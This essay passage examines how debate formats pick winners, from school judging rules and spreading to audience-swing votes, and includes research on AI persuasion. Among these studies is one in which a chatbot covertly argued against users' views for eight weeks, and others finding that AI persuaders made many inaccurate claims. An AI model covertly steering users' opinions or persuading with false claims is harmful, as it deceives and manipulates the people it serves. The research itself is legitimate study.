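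Judges in other organizations would treat this round differently. WUDC tells judges to give an unanswered argument at least some credit, but a seriously implausible one provides little or no support for a case. It also warns debaters not to expect the judge to refute arguments for them, so a British Parliamentary judge might go either way. The National Speech & Debate Association's *World Schools Debate Ballot*, which is for another team format, has the judge mark down a weak argument even if the other team never exposed it, so Ana would have a good chance there. She would also have a good chance in the NCFCA, an American Christian league. Its *Choosing a Winner* (2025) simply asks judges to decide who "was most persuasive to you" and admits that even experienced judges can disagree. The same speeches can therefore produce different winners under different rulebooks, which supports Krabbe's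 view that a verdict is relative to whoever is evaluating.

The strict rule has a sensible purpose, since students choose neither their topic nor their side, and exposing bad arguments is the opponent's job. But an unanswered argument hasn't necessarily passed a test. When Polus could find nothing wrong with Socrates' argument, he had considered each step and accepted it, while Ana may have just run out of time. If debaters drop good and bad arguments equally often, the fact that an argument was dropped has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a listener should learn nothing from it about whether the argument is good. A drop is some evidence for the argument if debaters tend to skip the ones they can't answer, although they also skip the ones that seem too silly to bother with.

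### Why debaters began to talk so fast

Making an argument usually takes less time than answering one. If a claim takes 15 seconds to state and 30 seconds to refute, an eight-minute speech has room for 32 claims, and refuting them all takes 16 minutes. A judge who counts every unanswered claim as true gives debaters a strong reason to make more claims than their opponents have time to answer.

The speech order in policy debate makes this worse. Only a questioning period separates the negative's second constructive speech from its first rebuttal. The affirmative then has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of material. To cover all of it in the same detail, the speaker would have to talk 2.6 times as fast as the negative did.

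"Spreading," a blend of "speed" and "reading," means speaking extremely fast so that the opponent will fail to answer something. Some debaters reach about 350 words a minute, roughly twice the pace of ordinary conversation. The practice began in policy debate, dominated American school tournaments in the 1990s and then caught on in Lincoln-Douglas debate. It lasted because a debater who speeds up can answer more and leave the opponent more to answer, whatever the opponent does. But if both double their speed, neither gains an advantage and the judge has twice as much to write down.

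Ted Cruz, a national debating champion before he became a senator, called spreading "a pernicious disease." Its defenders think it makes debates deeper, because debaters can present more evidence and more nuanced positions in the time they have. They have a point, because a debater with time for only three arguments may choose the three that sound best to a stranger. But under a strict rule about dropped arguments, debaters will use some of the extra speed to make claims that, like the one about the herons, are useful mainly because the opponent might miss them.

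Public forum, which began in 2002, was partly a response. People first called it Ted Turner debate, after the founder of CNN, and its "crossfire" questioning periods imitate a CNN talk show. According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Public Forum Debate Ballot*, debaters should be clear to a "non-specialist citizen judge", much like a juror. Such a judge can't write down thirty rapid claims, and won't give credit for a claim he or she didn't catch. Judges in the Ronald Reagan Debate Series similarly take the perspective of the average American voter and may take off points for too much debate jargon, according to the Reagan Foundation's *Official Judge's Handbook*.

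Lay judges haven't entirely solved the problem, and delivery at the highest levels of public forum has been getting faster too. A lay judge is probably easier to impress with a pleasant voice and a confident manner than a former debater with a full page of notes. Replacing trained judges with lay ones may therefore only change how debaters win with bad arguments.

WUDC tries to avoid both problems. Its judges give no credit for the number of arguments, and they can't find an argument persuasive if they don't understand it. They can reward style only insofar as it helps get a reason across.

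### What judges do with their own opinions

Public forum judges are supposed to decide the round as the students debated it and leave their personal beliefs out. *Public Forum Debate Judging*, a handout that quotes the ballot, calls this being a "non-interventional judge." WUDC judges should imagine that they are an "ordinary intelligent voter" who reads the newspapers closely but has no specialist knowledge and no prior opinion about the motion. This voter is open-minded, comes from no particular country and isn't fooled by sophistry. WUDC admits that hardly any real person is like this.

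Real judges, many of them former debaters, have preferences, and in American policy debate these have names. A *tabula rasa* ("blank slate") judge tries to start with no views and expects the debaters to argue even about how to decide the round. A policymaker asks whether the plan would be better than the alternative, and a games player mostly cares whether both teams had a fair chance. Debaters also describe judges as "tech over truth" or "truth over tech," depending on whether the judge gives more weight to the flow or to common sense. The heron argument would do well with a "tech" judge and badly with a "truth" judge. Teams often ask about these preferences before a round and adapt to the answer, much as the orators Plato described studied what their listeners liked.

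There is a good case for asking judges to set their beliefs aside. Suppose that seven in ten judges already think the dam leaks. If they all vote by belief, Ana's side wins 70 percent of its rounds whether the dam leaks or not, and a verdict shows only what the judge believed before the round. Ben would have no reason to research evaporation, since no argument could win over those judges. If the judges instead vote for whoever argued better, both debaters have a reason to look for evidence and prepare replies. And if the truth is even slightly easier to defend, the verdicts will start to favor it.

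A judge who sets aside prejudices also sets aside knowledge. Suppose a retired engineer judges the dam debate and notices that Ben's evaporation figure is ten times too high. The ordinary intelligent voter wouldn't know this, so the engineer should ignore it unless Ana objects. Suppose also that the engineer's own opinions about dams are right 80 percent of the time, while verdicts that follow the rules favor the correct side 60 percent of the time. A resident who wants to know about the dam would then do better to ask for the engineer's opinion than to rely on the verdict.

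On most political motions the judges lack such expertise, and letting them vote their opinions would probably not make the verdicts more accurate. The rule against doing so is fair to the debaters, but whether it also helps find the truth depends on how well they catch each other's mistakes.

### What the judge never hears

Judges can't do much to fill the gaps. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Judge Instructions and Guidelines* describe them as "silent evaluators" who may not interrupt the debate or confer with other judges, so a judge who wonders whether the town has any birdwatchers can't ask.

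The debaters have reasons to keep quiet too. Ben could give up three arguments because he had a fourth that was enough to win. But a debater who realizes halfway through that the opponent's main argument is right can't say so without losing the round, even if, like Socrates, they would rather be refuted than refute someone else. In British Parliamentary, the second team on each side also has to stay consistent with the first, so if the first team said something false, the second has to build on it or avoid it. So the judge never learns which points the debaters privately think are settled, even though that would help someone trying to find the answer.

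American rules do punish debaters who misrepresent their evidence. Debaters who quote a source must name the author and year, and must produce the text if the opponent asks. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's rules, a team can formally accuse its opponents of distorting or inventing evidence, and the judge then stops the round to examine it. The accused team loses if the accusation is right; otherwise, the accuser loses. This should deter both fabrication and frivolous complaints. But the judge checks only whether the author wrote those words, so a debater can still win by accurately quoting someone who was mistaken. British Parliamentary debaters can't look anything up, so they have even less protection against an opponent who confidently states a statistic that nobody in the room can check.

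Tournament records can't show how often judges pick the correct side anyway, because organizers look for motions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and those rarely have a known answer. Some experiments with AI debaters, which are also assigned sides, avoid this problem by using questions whose answers are known.

### Side and speaking order

A tournament can count how often each side wins, even if nobody knows which side is right. Judging by the rules, organizers seem to worry that one side may have an advantage. Policy and Lincoln-Douglas give both sides equal total time, and every entry debates both sides during a tournament. In Lincoln-Douglas, the affirmative speaks first and last but has only four minutes to answer the negative's seven-minute opening speech. In public forum, the team that wins the coin toss chooses either its side or the speaking order, and the other team makes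 the remaining choice. The winner can therefore choose to speak last if it thinks that is worth more than having the easier side.

In British Parliamentary debate, the opening teams finish speaking before the closing teams start, so they can answer the closing teams only through short interruptions. The last opposition speaker may not introduce new arguments, since nobody would have a chance to reply. When teams couldn't answer each other, the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) has the judges assess for themselves how robust the arguments were. This is one of the few cases where the judges' own reasoning officially affects the result.

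Small differences in win rates are easy to overinterpret. Even if two sides are evenly matched, one of them will fairly often win 55 or more of 100 rounds by chance. A side that wins 550 of 1,000 almost certainly has some advantage. Because the tournament assigns the sides, that advantage is unlikely to come from better debaters being on one side. It could come from the speaking order, the judges' sympathies, or one side having easier arguments to make. It could also come from that side being right, so a lopsided result on a single motion doesn't prove that the format is biased.

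A win by the favored side gives a listener weaker evidence than a win by the other side, but the difference is small when the advantage is modest. If speaking last raises the affirmative's chances of winning from 60 to 65 percent when it is right and from 40 to 45 percent when it is wrong, a previously undecided listener should be 59 percent confident in the affirmative after an affirmative win and 61 percent confident in the negative after a negative win.

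### What arguing a side does to the debater

Tournaments are also a good place to test whether people come to believe what they argue, because a random draw decides which side they take. In politics and law, people often choose the side they already agree with, so it is hard to tell whether arguing changed their minds. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries about 19 motions at four British Parliamentary competitions. These took place in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019 and, online, in Amsterdam in 2020 and at the London School of Economics in 2021.

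The debaters filled in one survey at the start of the tournament, before they knew the motions. In each round they filled in another after their 15 minutes of preparation and a third right after the debate, before they heard the result. The researchers measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that some statement was true, where its truth would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen border-free area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK.
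- **Confidence in the side.** Debaters gave the probability that their side of the motion would come out ahead in most of the *other* rooms, which separates faith in the case from faith in one's own skill.
- **Donations.** Debaters divided real money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

Debaters had a reason to report what they really thought, because more accurate answers to the first two kinds of question improved their chance of winning a cash prize.

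Before the debaters drew sides, the two future groups had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs were 7.2 percentage points apart, with each group leaning toward the facts that suited its side. They also differed by 5.9 points in their confidence that a given side would win in other debates. Their donations did not yet clearly differ.

Listening to each other for an hour mostly didn't bring the two sides back together. After the debate, the gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points, and the gap in confidence, which the researchers measured afterward only at the online tournaments, was 7.9. A small gap in donations had also appeared. None of the changes from before the debate to after it was statistically reliable. The study had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, so it could have missed a smaller convergence.

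The debaters learned something about the opposing case without moving much closer to it. In the online tournaments, the number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 on average, and the share of their listed arguments that favored their own side fell from 57 to 54.5 percent. On the second day, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80 percent as large as it had been right after the debates.

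The gap in factual beliefs was less than half as large among debaters with more years of practice, but they were just as biased in their confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The judges at the online tournaments, who had no side to defend, answered the same factual questions more accurately, with a 69 percent chance of winning the prize compared with about 65 percent for the debaters. These judges expected the debaters to be biased, and when asked to predict how much, they overestimated the bias in factual beliefs.

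On average, these effects were about a fifth the size of those in earlier laboratory studies, and they varied a lot from motion to motion. But because a draw determined the sides, debaters who moved toward their own side were moving toward an arbitrary answer. For each factual statement, one group moved toward the truth and the other away from it. So when a debater's sincerity impresses a listener, some of that sincerity may have come from being assigned the side. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their side may also have scored higher, although Schwardmann and colleagues describe that evidence as only indicative.

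More encouragingly, the gap in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters shrank from 4.6 points before the debates to 1.4 points afterward. The initial gap was in the direction one would expect from their politics. The researchers suggest that nothing in the debates reinforced these differences, since many people were arguing against their own leanings. Both estimates are rough, so some of the drop may be due to chance. Still, the result fits the idea that people benefit more from hearing the other side when they aren't trying to beat it.

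### What students get out of it

Even if school debate is a poor way to find the truth, it could still be a good way to teach reading and reasoning. Schueler and Larned (2024) studied this in *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going*, using data from Boston schools that mostly serve low-income students of color. The Boston Debate League supports 40 school teams in Boston and two neighboring cities. Schueler and Larned followed students over ten years, including about 3,500 who took part in the league.

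Students who join a debate team may already be better readers than those who don't. To account for this, researchers compared each student's results with the same student's results at other times, which removes any difference between students that stays constant. Debate raised scores in English language arts by 0.13 standard deviations, about two-thirds of what an average ninth grader learns in a year. Most of the improvement was in analytical rather than rote skills, and the students who were doing worst before they joined gained the most. Debaters were also more likely to finish high school and go on to college.

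This method can't rule out that some students joined just as they were becoming more serious about school. But students who were working harder in general would probably have improved in math too, and Brookings' *How competitive debate can improve public education* notes that the study found no significant effect on math scores, attendance or discipline. That makes it more likely that debate itself taught the students to read and argue better. AERA's *School Debate Programs Linked to Improvements in Academic Achievement* points out that the results may not carry over to students who would never choose to join a team.

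English scores don't show whether debaters end up with more accurate beliefs. Better reading should make them harder to fool, and a student who has argued both sides of national health insurance presumably knows more about it than one who has argued neither. But the field experiments give some reason to doubt that debaters' beliefs become more accurate, at least about the side they argued last. Schueler and Larned recommended that future studies test debaters on other skills, including telling fact from opinion.

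## Winning over an audience: televised and public debates

School debaters have to convince a judge who tries to follow a rulebook. A candidate on television or a guest on a YouTube show speaks to whoever is watching, and those viewers don't take notes to track the arguments and may prefer the side they already agreed with. Public debates differ in who picks the winner and what the speakers gain by winning.

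An election debate has no official winner. Pollsters, journalists and the campaigns all name one, and they often disagree, as they did about Bos and Balkenende. The candidates want votes and a line that news programs will replay, and they dread a blunder because it would be replayed too. According to University of Utah Magazine's *Opposing Arguments*, 72 percent of the people who watched the first debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney in 2012 told Gallup that Romney had clearly won, but he lost the election the next month.

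A staged debate has an official winner. Intelligence Squared US, a New York series now called Open to Debate, lets the audience vote for, against or undecided before and after the debate, and the side that gains more support wins. The Soho Forum, also in New York, uses the same rule and gives the winner a Tootsie Roll. The Munk Debates in Toronto also poll the audience twice. At a Munk debate in November 2022, the share of the audience who agreed that people shouldn't trust the mainstream media rose from 48 to 67 percent. The speakers at these events are mostly writers, academics and politicians who believe what they argue, and winning probably brings them little beyond prestige.

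Some online shows have no final vote. In *Surrounded*, which Jubilee Media publishes on YouTube, one person sits in the middle of a circle of about twenty opponents and states a claim. The opponents race to a chair to argue against it, one at a time. The others in the circle can raise red flags, and once most of them have done so, the person in the chair has to leave it. The opponents therefore vote only on speakers from their own side. Beyond that, success depends on which short clips viewers watch and share. A speaker can gain followers from a clip that only makes an opponent look foolish, and both sides can cut clips from the same conversation and claim victory.

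### Do election debates change votes?

Election debates draw the biggest audiences, and commentators like to explain an election by a witty remark or a gaffe in one of them. In *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, Le Pennec and Pons (2019) tested whether debates have this influence by combining surveys from 62 elections in ten countries, with 253,000 observations. The surveys covered 56 televised debates held before 31 of those elections.

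On each day of the last two months before an election, interviewers asked a new group of people how they meant to vote. After the election, they asked the same people how they had voted. The two answers matched for 71 percent of people first interviewed two months before the election and 88 percent of those first interviewed the day before.

If a debate helps people make up their minds, those interviewed just after it should stick to their answers more often than those interviewed just before. Consistency rises anyway as the election gets closer, but the debates took place at different points in different campaigns, so Le Pennec and Pons could separate the debates' effect from this rise. They found no effect, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than half a percentage point, or about 3 percent of the whole two-month rise.

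This method could have detected some effects that ordinary polls miss. If a debate moves equal numbers of voters to each of two candidates, the polls don't change, but more voters have settled on their final choice. Le Pennec and Pons didn't find such an increase either. They also found no effect among people who said they had watched, in close races, or for the first debate of a campaign.

A debate may impress viewers for an evening without changing their vote. In a laboratory experiment with 145 people, Kim Fridkin and colleagues found that the last presidential debate of 2004 had large effects on opinions of the candidates immediately afterward. Le Pennec and Pons, who measured vote intentions one to three days after each debate, suggest that the effects had already faded by then. Debates between parliamentary candidates in some low-income democracies have changed votes substantially,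 perhaps because voters there had heard little about the candidates before, while voters in rich countries have usually heard a great deal.

An average over 56 debates can obscure an important exception, and the surveys end in 2017. In June 2024, Joe Biden did so badly against Donald Trump that many Democrats urged him to withdraw, and he left the race within a month. That debate changed the election mainly by changing the minds of politicians and donors, which a survey of how voters decide isn't designed to detect.

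### Kennedy and Nixon on the radio

The most famous story about a televised debate is that people who heard John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon on the radio in September 1960 thought Nixon had won, while people who watched on television preferred Kennedy. Both groups heard the same words, so if the story is true, the arguments can't explain why they picked different winners.

The evidence from 1960 is thin. According to a blog post from Oxford University Press, the polling firm Sindlinger seems to have surveyed only 282 radio listeners. About 88 percent of American households had a television, and those who relied on radio were more likely to be rural and Protestant. Many of them may have opposed Kennedy, a Catholic from Massachusetts, before the debate. David Vancil and Sue Pendell reviewed the reports in 1987 and found mostly anecdotes, plus a few surveys too small and unrepresentative to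 support a firm conclusion. Media Myth Alert's *Some dubious election history from Al Jazeera English* (2012) treats their article as conclusive and calls the story a myth.

Kennedy may still have done better with television viewers than with radio listeners in his 1960 debate with Nixon. The political scientist James Druckman later randomly assigned people to watch the debate or listen to it, so that the listeners weren't unusually rural or Protestant. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes his finding that the viewers were significantly more likely to think Kennedy had won. His participants weren't voters in 1960 and presumably knew who had become president, but that was true of both groups. The experiment is decent evidence that a debater's appearance can affect who seems to win, though the old surveys prove very little.

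### The arithmetic of audience swing

If the organizers of a staged debate counted only the final vote, the side that was more popular to begin with would usually win. The audience swing is an attempt to measure what the debate itself did. Suppose that 100 people vote as follows:

| | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| After | 48 | 45 | 7 |
| Change | +8 | +15 | −23 |

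The side against the motion wins by 15 points to 8, although more people still agree with the other side.

These totals don't show who changed their minds. Perhaps nobody switched sides, and the undecided split 15 to 8 against the motion. Or perhaps 20 supporters of the motion turned against it, 15 opponents came round to it, and the undecided split 13 to 10 in its favor. Both cases produce the same totals. In the second, each side converted half of the other and the side for the motion won more of the undecided, but it still lost the debate because it started with more supporters and so lost more people when half of them left.

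In *Winning a Debate*, Dylan O'Connell found six debates, out of 88 held by Intelligence Squared, in which the losing side had won over a larger proportion of both its opponents and the undecided than the winning side did. One was a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous. The side for the motion started with 57 percent of the audience and its opponents with 25. It converted 44 percent of its opponents and lost only 26 percent of its own supporters to them. But 26 percent of 57 is about 15 points of the audience, while 44 percent of 25 is only 11. The side for the motion finished one point down and its opponents ten points up, so the opponents won.

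If 60 people start on one side and 40 on the other, and each side converts a fifth of the other, the totals become 56 and 44. So when both sides are equally persuasive, the side that started behind wins. A side that starts with 90 percent can also gain at most 10 points. In O'Connell's data, the side for the motion began with at least 60 percent in seven debates and lost six of them. The sample is small, though, and he found no such pattern when the side against the motion started far ahead. The economist Robin Hanson had reported something similar in *Why Refuse To Debate*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. In the 27 earlier debates he looked at, the initially unpopular side almost always gained a lot.

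Counting conversions as a proportion doesn't solve the problem. When O'Connell tried it, sides that started with at least half the audience nearly always won. He thinks the ordinary swing is reasonably fair unless one side starts far ahead, and that it serves the organizers' purposes well enough.

In *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, on his blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan calls the rule deeply flawed, even though he had just won a debate under it. He says that a debater whose position nobody accepts at the start can't lose. That is true if everyone starts on the other side, since the unpopular side can only gain, but not if many people are undecided. A position that goes from 0 to 5 percent loses by 40 points if its rival goes from 50 to 95.

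### Can the first vote be trusted?

The swing between the first and final audience votes is accurate only if the first vote is. Audience members who support the motion can appear to change their minds by voting against it at first and for it at the end. In an audience of 200, each person who does this adds half a percentage point to the supporting side's swing and subtracts half a point from the opposing side's.

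Before a Soho Forum debate on December 8, someone on the negative side published a note suggesting that supporters vote insincerely. The negative side won by 2.43 points, a margin that three insincere voters out of 200 would have been enough to reverse. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, Epstein, the forum's director, says he has no real evidence that the suggestion affected the result, and argues that cheaters on the two sides tend to cancel each other out. But he treats any margin below 5 points as a tie, which covers 14 of the forum's first 60 debates.

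In *Debating Economics* (2009), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubted that 30 percent of an audience could really have no opinion on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. People who buy a ticket to a debate have usually thought about its subject. He also found it odd that the number of undecided voters fell a lot during every debate he looked at. If the audience were weighing the evidence, some of those who arrived with an opinion should have become unsure.

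A voter can also be sincere both times but interpret the motion differently the second time. Caplan once defended the motion "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere" and lost. On Econlib (2013), he suggested that many people first voted for it because they broadly favored immigration, then voted against it when they realized it was meant literally. He admits that this explanation suits him, and his main evidence is that it describes his own teammate. Still, the problem is familiar from one-line polls about complicated policies.

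The result also depends on who attends. In September 2016, Open to Debate applied its swing rule to the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and its live audience gave Clinton the win by a wide margin. But people who choose to attend such an event aren't a representative sample of American voters. Filling the hall with friends doesn't help a debater under this rule unless the friends are willing to lie. If they vote honestly, they only raise the debater's share of the first vote.

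Open to Debate published a more hopeful analysis of 119 of its debates. It excluded undecided votes and found that the winner's share of the remaining votes rose by an average of 10.3 points. This average would be positive even if people voted at random, because the winner is by definition the side that gained. But an average shift of ten points is probably too large to be only noise, which suggests that some people change their minds.

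The median shift was largest on science and technology, at 15.3 points, compared with 7.6 on politics. The author thinks audiences know least about science and have fewer party loyalties to guide them on it. If so, debates shift opinion most on the subjects that audiences are least able to judge.

### What an audience vote measures

John Donvan, who moderates the Intelligence Squared debates, told Slate (2015) that the audience votes on "which side argued the best." The votes, taken before and after each debate, don't quite measure that. An honest listener who thinks one side argued brilliantly but still disagrees with it will vote the same way twice and add nothing to that side's swing. Robert Rosenkranz, who founded the series, says that people who voted the same way both times often tell him they found the other side's case more respectable than they expected, a change the count also misses.

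The swing rewards arguments that the audience hadn't already taken into account. If everyone has known for years that the reservoir drops in winter, Ana gains nothing by saying so, however important it is. A new argument can do well even if it is weaker. Caplan suspects that the best way to win votes is to say something that the audience hadn't thought of before and that immediately sounds good. He finds that when he argues for open immigration in front of young Democrats, "Immigration could hurt poor Americans" works well against him for this reason.

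Scoring by swing is hardest on a popular view that is correct. If 90 percent of an audience already holds the correct view, its defenders can win over only the remaining 10 percent, while their opponents can win over any of the 90. Hanson's guess about the 27 debates was that giving an idea half the speaking time makes it seem closer to equally plausible. Tabarrok pointed out that opinion outside debates doesn't drift toward an even split in this way, and that people do settle many questions, such as whether the moon is made of cheese. Even on that question, the side that is wrong would probably win by swing if both sides had equal speaking time.

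### How winning teams argue

*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) compares winners and losers in the transcripts of 108 Intelligence Squared debates. Each debate opens with seven-minute speeches, continues with about half an hour of discussion and ends with two-minute closing speeches.

The researchers first identified each team's talking points, the words it used much more than its opponents did in the opening speeches. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance," these included "debt" for one team and "volunteer" for the other. They then identified discussion points, new words that one team introduced during the discussion and the other team used at least twice. Winning teams took up more of their opponents' discussion points than losing teams did. They also seemed to move further away from their own talking points, although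 that difference was less certain.

When debaters took up an opponent's point, they usually attacked it. The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and excluded 13 in which the two teams used the same word for different ideas. In the remaining 37, the other team challenged the point 26 times and supported it 7 times, and 4 cases were unclear. In the debate on millennials, one team told its opponents to look at the statistics. The winning team replied that the statistics were getting worse.

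From these patterns alone, a computer model could pick the winner 63 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Counting applause and laughter gave 60 percent. The number of words each team spoke didn't help predict the winner, unsurprisingly, since the format gives both teams about the same time.

This is one of the more encouraging findings about audiences, because listeners who want the truth should want debaters to answer each other, and this audience seems to reward them for it without a rule about dropped arguments. But the study can't show that replying caused the wins, since a team with a stronger case may find it easier to reply. It also doesn't show that the winners were right, because a good reply to a true point can win over an audience as easily as a good reply to a false one.

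### Are persuasive people more accurate?

Most motions in staged debates have no agreed answer, so organizers can't check how often the audience moves toward the truth. Researchers can instead check the factual claims that persuaders make and see whether the accurate ones persuade more, which is almost as useful.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and skilled people could persuade others. In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a persuader who argued for it, and then rated it again. Participants weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

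The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters. Each had made it to the semifinals or further in a big international tournament, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still did better, as it did against everyone else:

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points | The AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
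| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching and spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they made about 50% more factual claims, but the gain in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

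The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Debaters who spread exploit a rule about dropped arguments. Nobody kept track of dropped arguments in these conversations, but the extra claims still seem to have helped.

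Accuracy made little difference to persuasiveness. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. With so few groups, that gap is weak evidence on its own, but in individual conversations, too, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relationship with persuasion. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up," and false claims accompanied a feeling of having learned a lot just as often as true ones did.

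An earlier, larger study found that accuracy could fall as persuasiveness rose. It covered 19 AI models and nearly 77,000 people, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that arguments packed with facts and evidence changed the most minds, but that chatbots tended to be less accurate the more information they included. Accuracy doesn't have to fall, though. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but their listeners did little to reward accuracy.

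Most conspiracy theories are false, so debates about them come closer to having a known right answer. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it. When the researchers told the AI to supply relevant facts and counterarguments but not to try to persuade, belief still fell by 11.6 points. Another version of the AI wrote half as much and made a third fewer claims, and belief fell by 13.8 points, so the shorter version was not clearly worse. This seems to conflict with the idea that saying more wins debates, though a few more claims may matter less when a person has already heard eighteen.

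So facts can persuade people to give up false beliefs. But as Hackenburg and colleagues mention, other researchers have shown that AI can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories. If a skilled persuader can change people's minds in either direction, a change of mind is poor evidence of which view is right.

None of these conversations had an opponent. In a staged debate, a speaker who makes 37 claims faces someone who wants to refute them and has equal time to do it. These results therefore show how badly listeners do at catching false claims alone, but not how much a good opponent would help.

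### Open and covert persuasion

The participants in these experiments had also agreed to spend a quarter of an hour on one political question, which most people rarely do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when people had another chance to donate about four and a half months later.

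*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared a single persuasive conversation with persuasion during everyday chatbot use. The study gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

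Eight weeks of covert arguing moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger of AI persuasion, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues more broadly that persuasion in studies has not turned into persuasion in the real world.

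The comparison doesn't show that secrecy weakens persuasion, because the covert chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, and most people don't discuss that with a chatbot very often. The open conversation was entirely about economic policy. Disclosing the attempt to persuade doesn't seem to matter much either way, since belief in conspiracy theories fell by 9.1 points in *Just the Facts* even when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds. The simplest explanation is that people change their minds when they pay attention to an argument for a while.

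That would also help explain why staged debates seem to move audiences so much more than election debates move voters. An Intelligence Squared audience spends an hour and three-quarters on a single motion and votes before leaving the hall. A television viewer hears two candidates discuss a dozen subjects, then spends the following weeks hearing about the election from everyone else. The staged debate is better at changing opinions, at least for the evening, but changing an opinion doesn't help if it was already right. The covert chatbot argued against whatever its user believed, so on any question with a correct answer, it would have argued against that answer with some users.

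## A layperson against a specialist

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias tells Socrates that he has often gone with his brother and other doctors to see a patient who refused to take medicine or let the surgeon cut him. The doctor couldn't persuade the patient, but Gorgias could, using only rhetoric. He then goes further, claiming that if an orator and a doctor went to any city and argued before the Assembly over which of them should be its physician, the orator would get the job.

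At the bedside, Gorgias argues for the treatment the doctor has chosen, so the patient benefits from medical knowledge that Gorgias doesn't have. But when the orator argues against the doctor in the Assembly and wins, the city gets a physician who knows no medicine.

Socrates asks who exactly finds the orator more convincing, and Gorgias accepts each step of what follows:

1. The orator convinces a crowd better than the doctor does.
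2. The crowd doesn't know medicine. People who know it would not find the orator more convincing.
3. The orator doesn't know medicine either.
4. So, among people who don't know, someone who doesn't know is more convincing than someone who does.

This doesn't embarrass Gorgias, who thinks it very convenient to be a match for every profession after learning only one art. He also denies that teachers of rhetoric are to blame when pupils misuse it, since nobody blames a boxing trainer whose pupil hits his own father. Barney answers in *Gorgias' Defense* that boxers rarely beat their parents, while people misuse rhetoric so often that Gorgias feels he has to defend it.

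Gorgias has a better reply when Socrates says that a city building walls or harbors takes advice from master builders. He points out that Athens built its own on the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, who were politicians. Deciding whether a city needs a harbor takes more than knowledge of masonry. Likewise, a doctor who knows whether a drug works has no special authority on how much the city should spend on it. Socrates' worry applies when the layperson disputes something covered by the specialist's training.

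### How a specialist can lose

Socrates mentions in passing that an orator couldn't teach a large crowd about important matters in a short time. Neither could the doctor, and this hurts the doctor more because the doctor's case may depend on the crowd learning something.

School debaters can make claims faster than their opponents can answer them. A specialist debating a layperson has a worse problem, because listeners may need background knowledge to see what is wrong with a false claim. In the 1990s the anthropologist Eugenie Scott, who opposed the teaching of creationism in American schools, named the "Gish gallop" after Duane Gish, a creationist who packed more claims into a speech than a biologist could answer. The tactic works even without a rule about dropped arguments, as long as listeners assume that the specialist had no answer to the remaining claims.

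In the dispute over the origin of COVID-19, for example, it takes one sentence to say that investigators found 92 possible cases in Wuhan from before the first confirmed one. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* gives the longer story. Researchers working with the World Health Organization searched 76,253 hospital records of fever, flu and similar illnesses, and picked out 92 patients whose symptoms were compatible with COVID-19. Doctors reviewed these cases more closely and rejected all of them. The team also tested the blood of 67 of the patients, and every test was negative.

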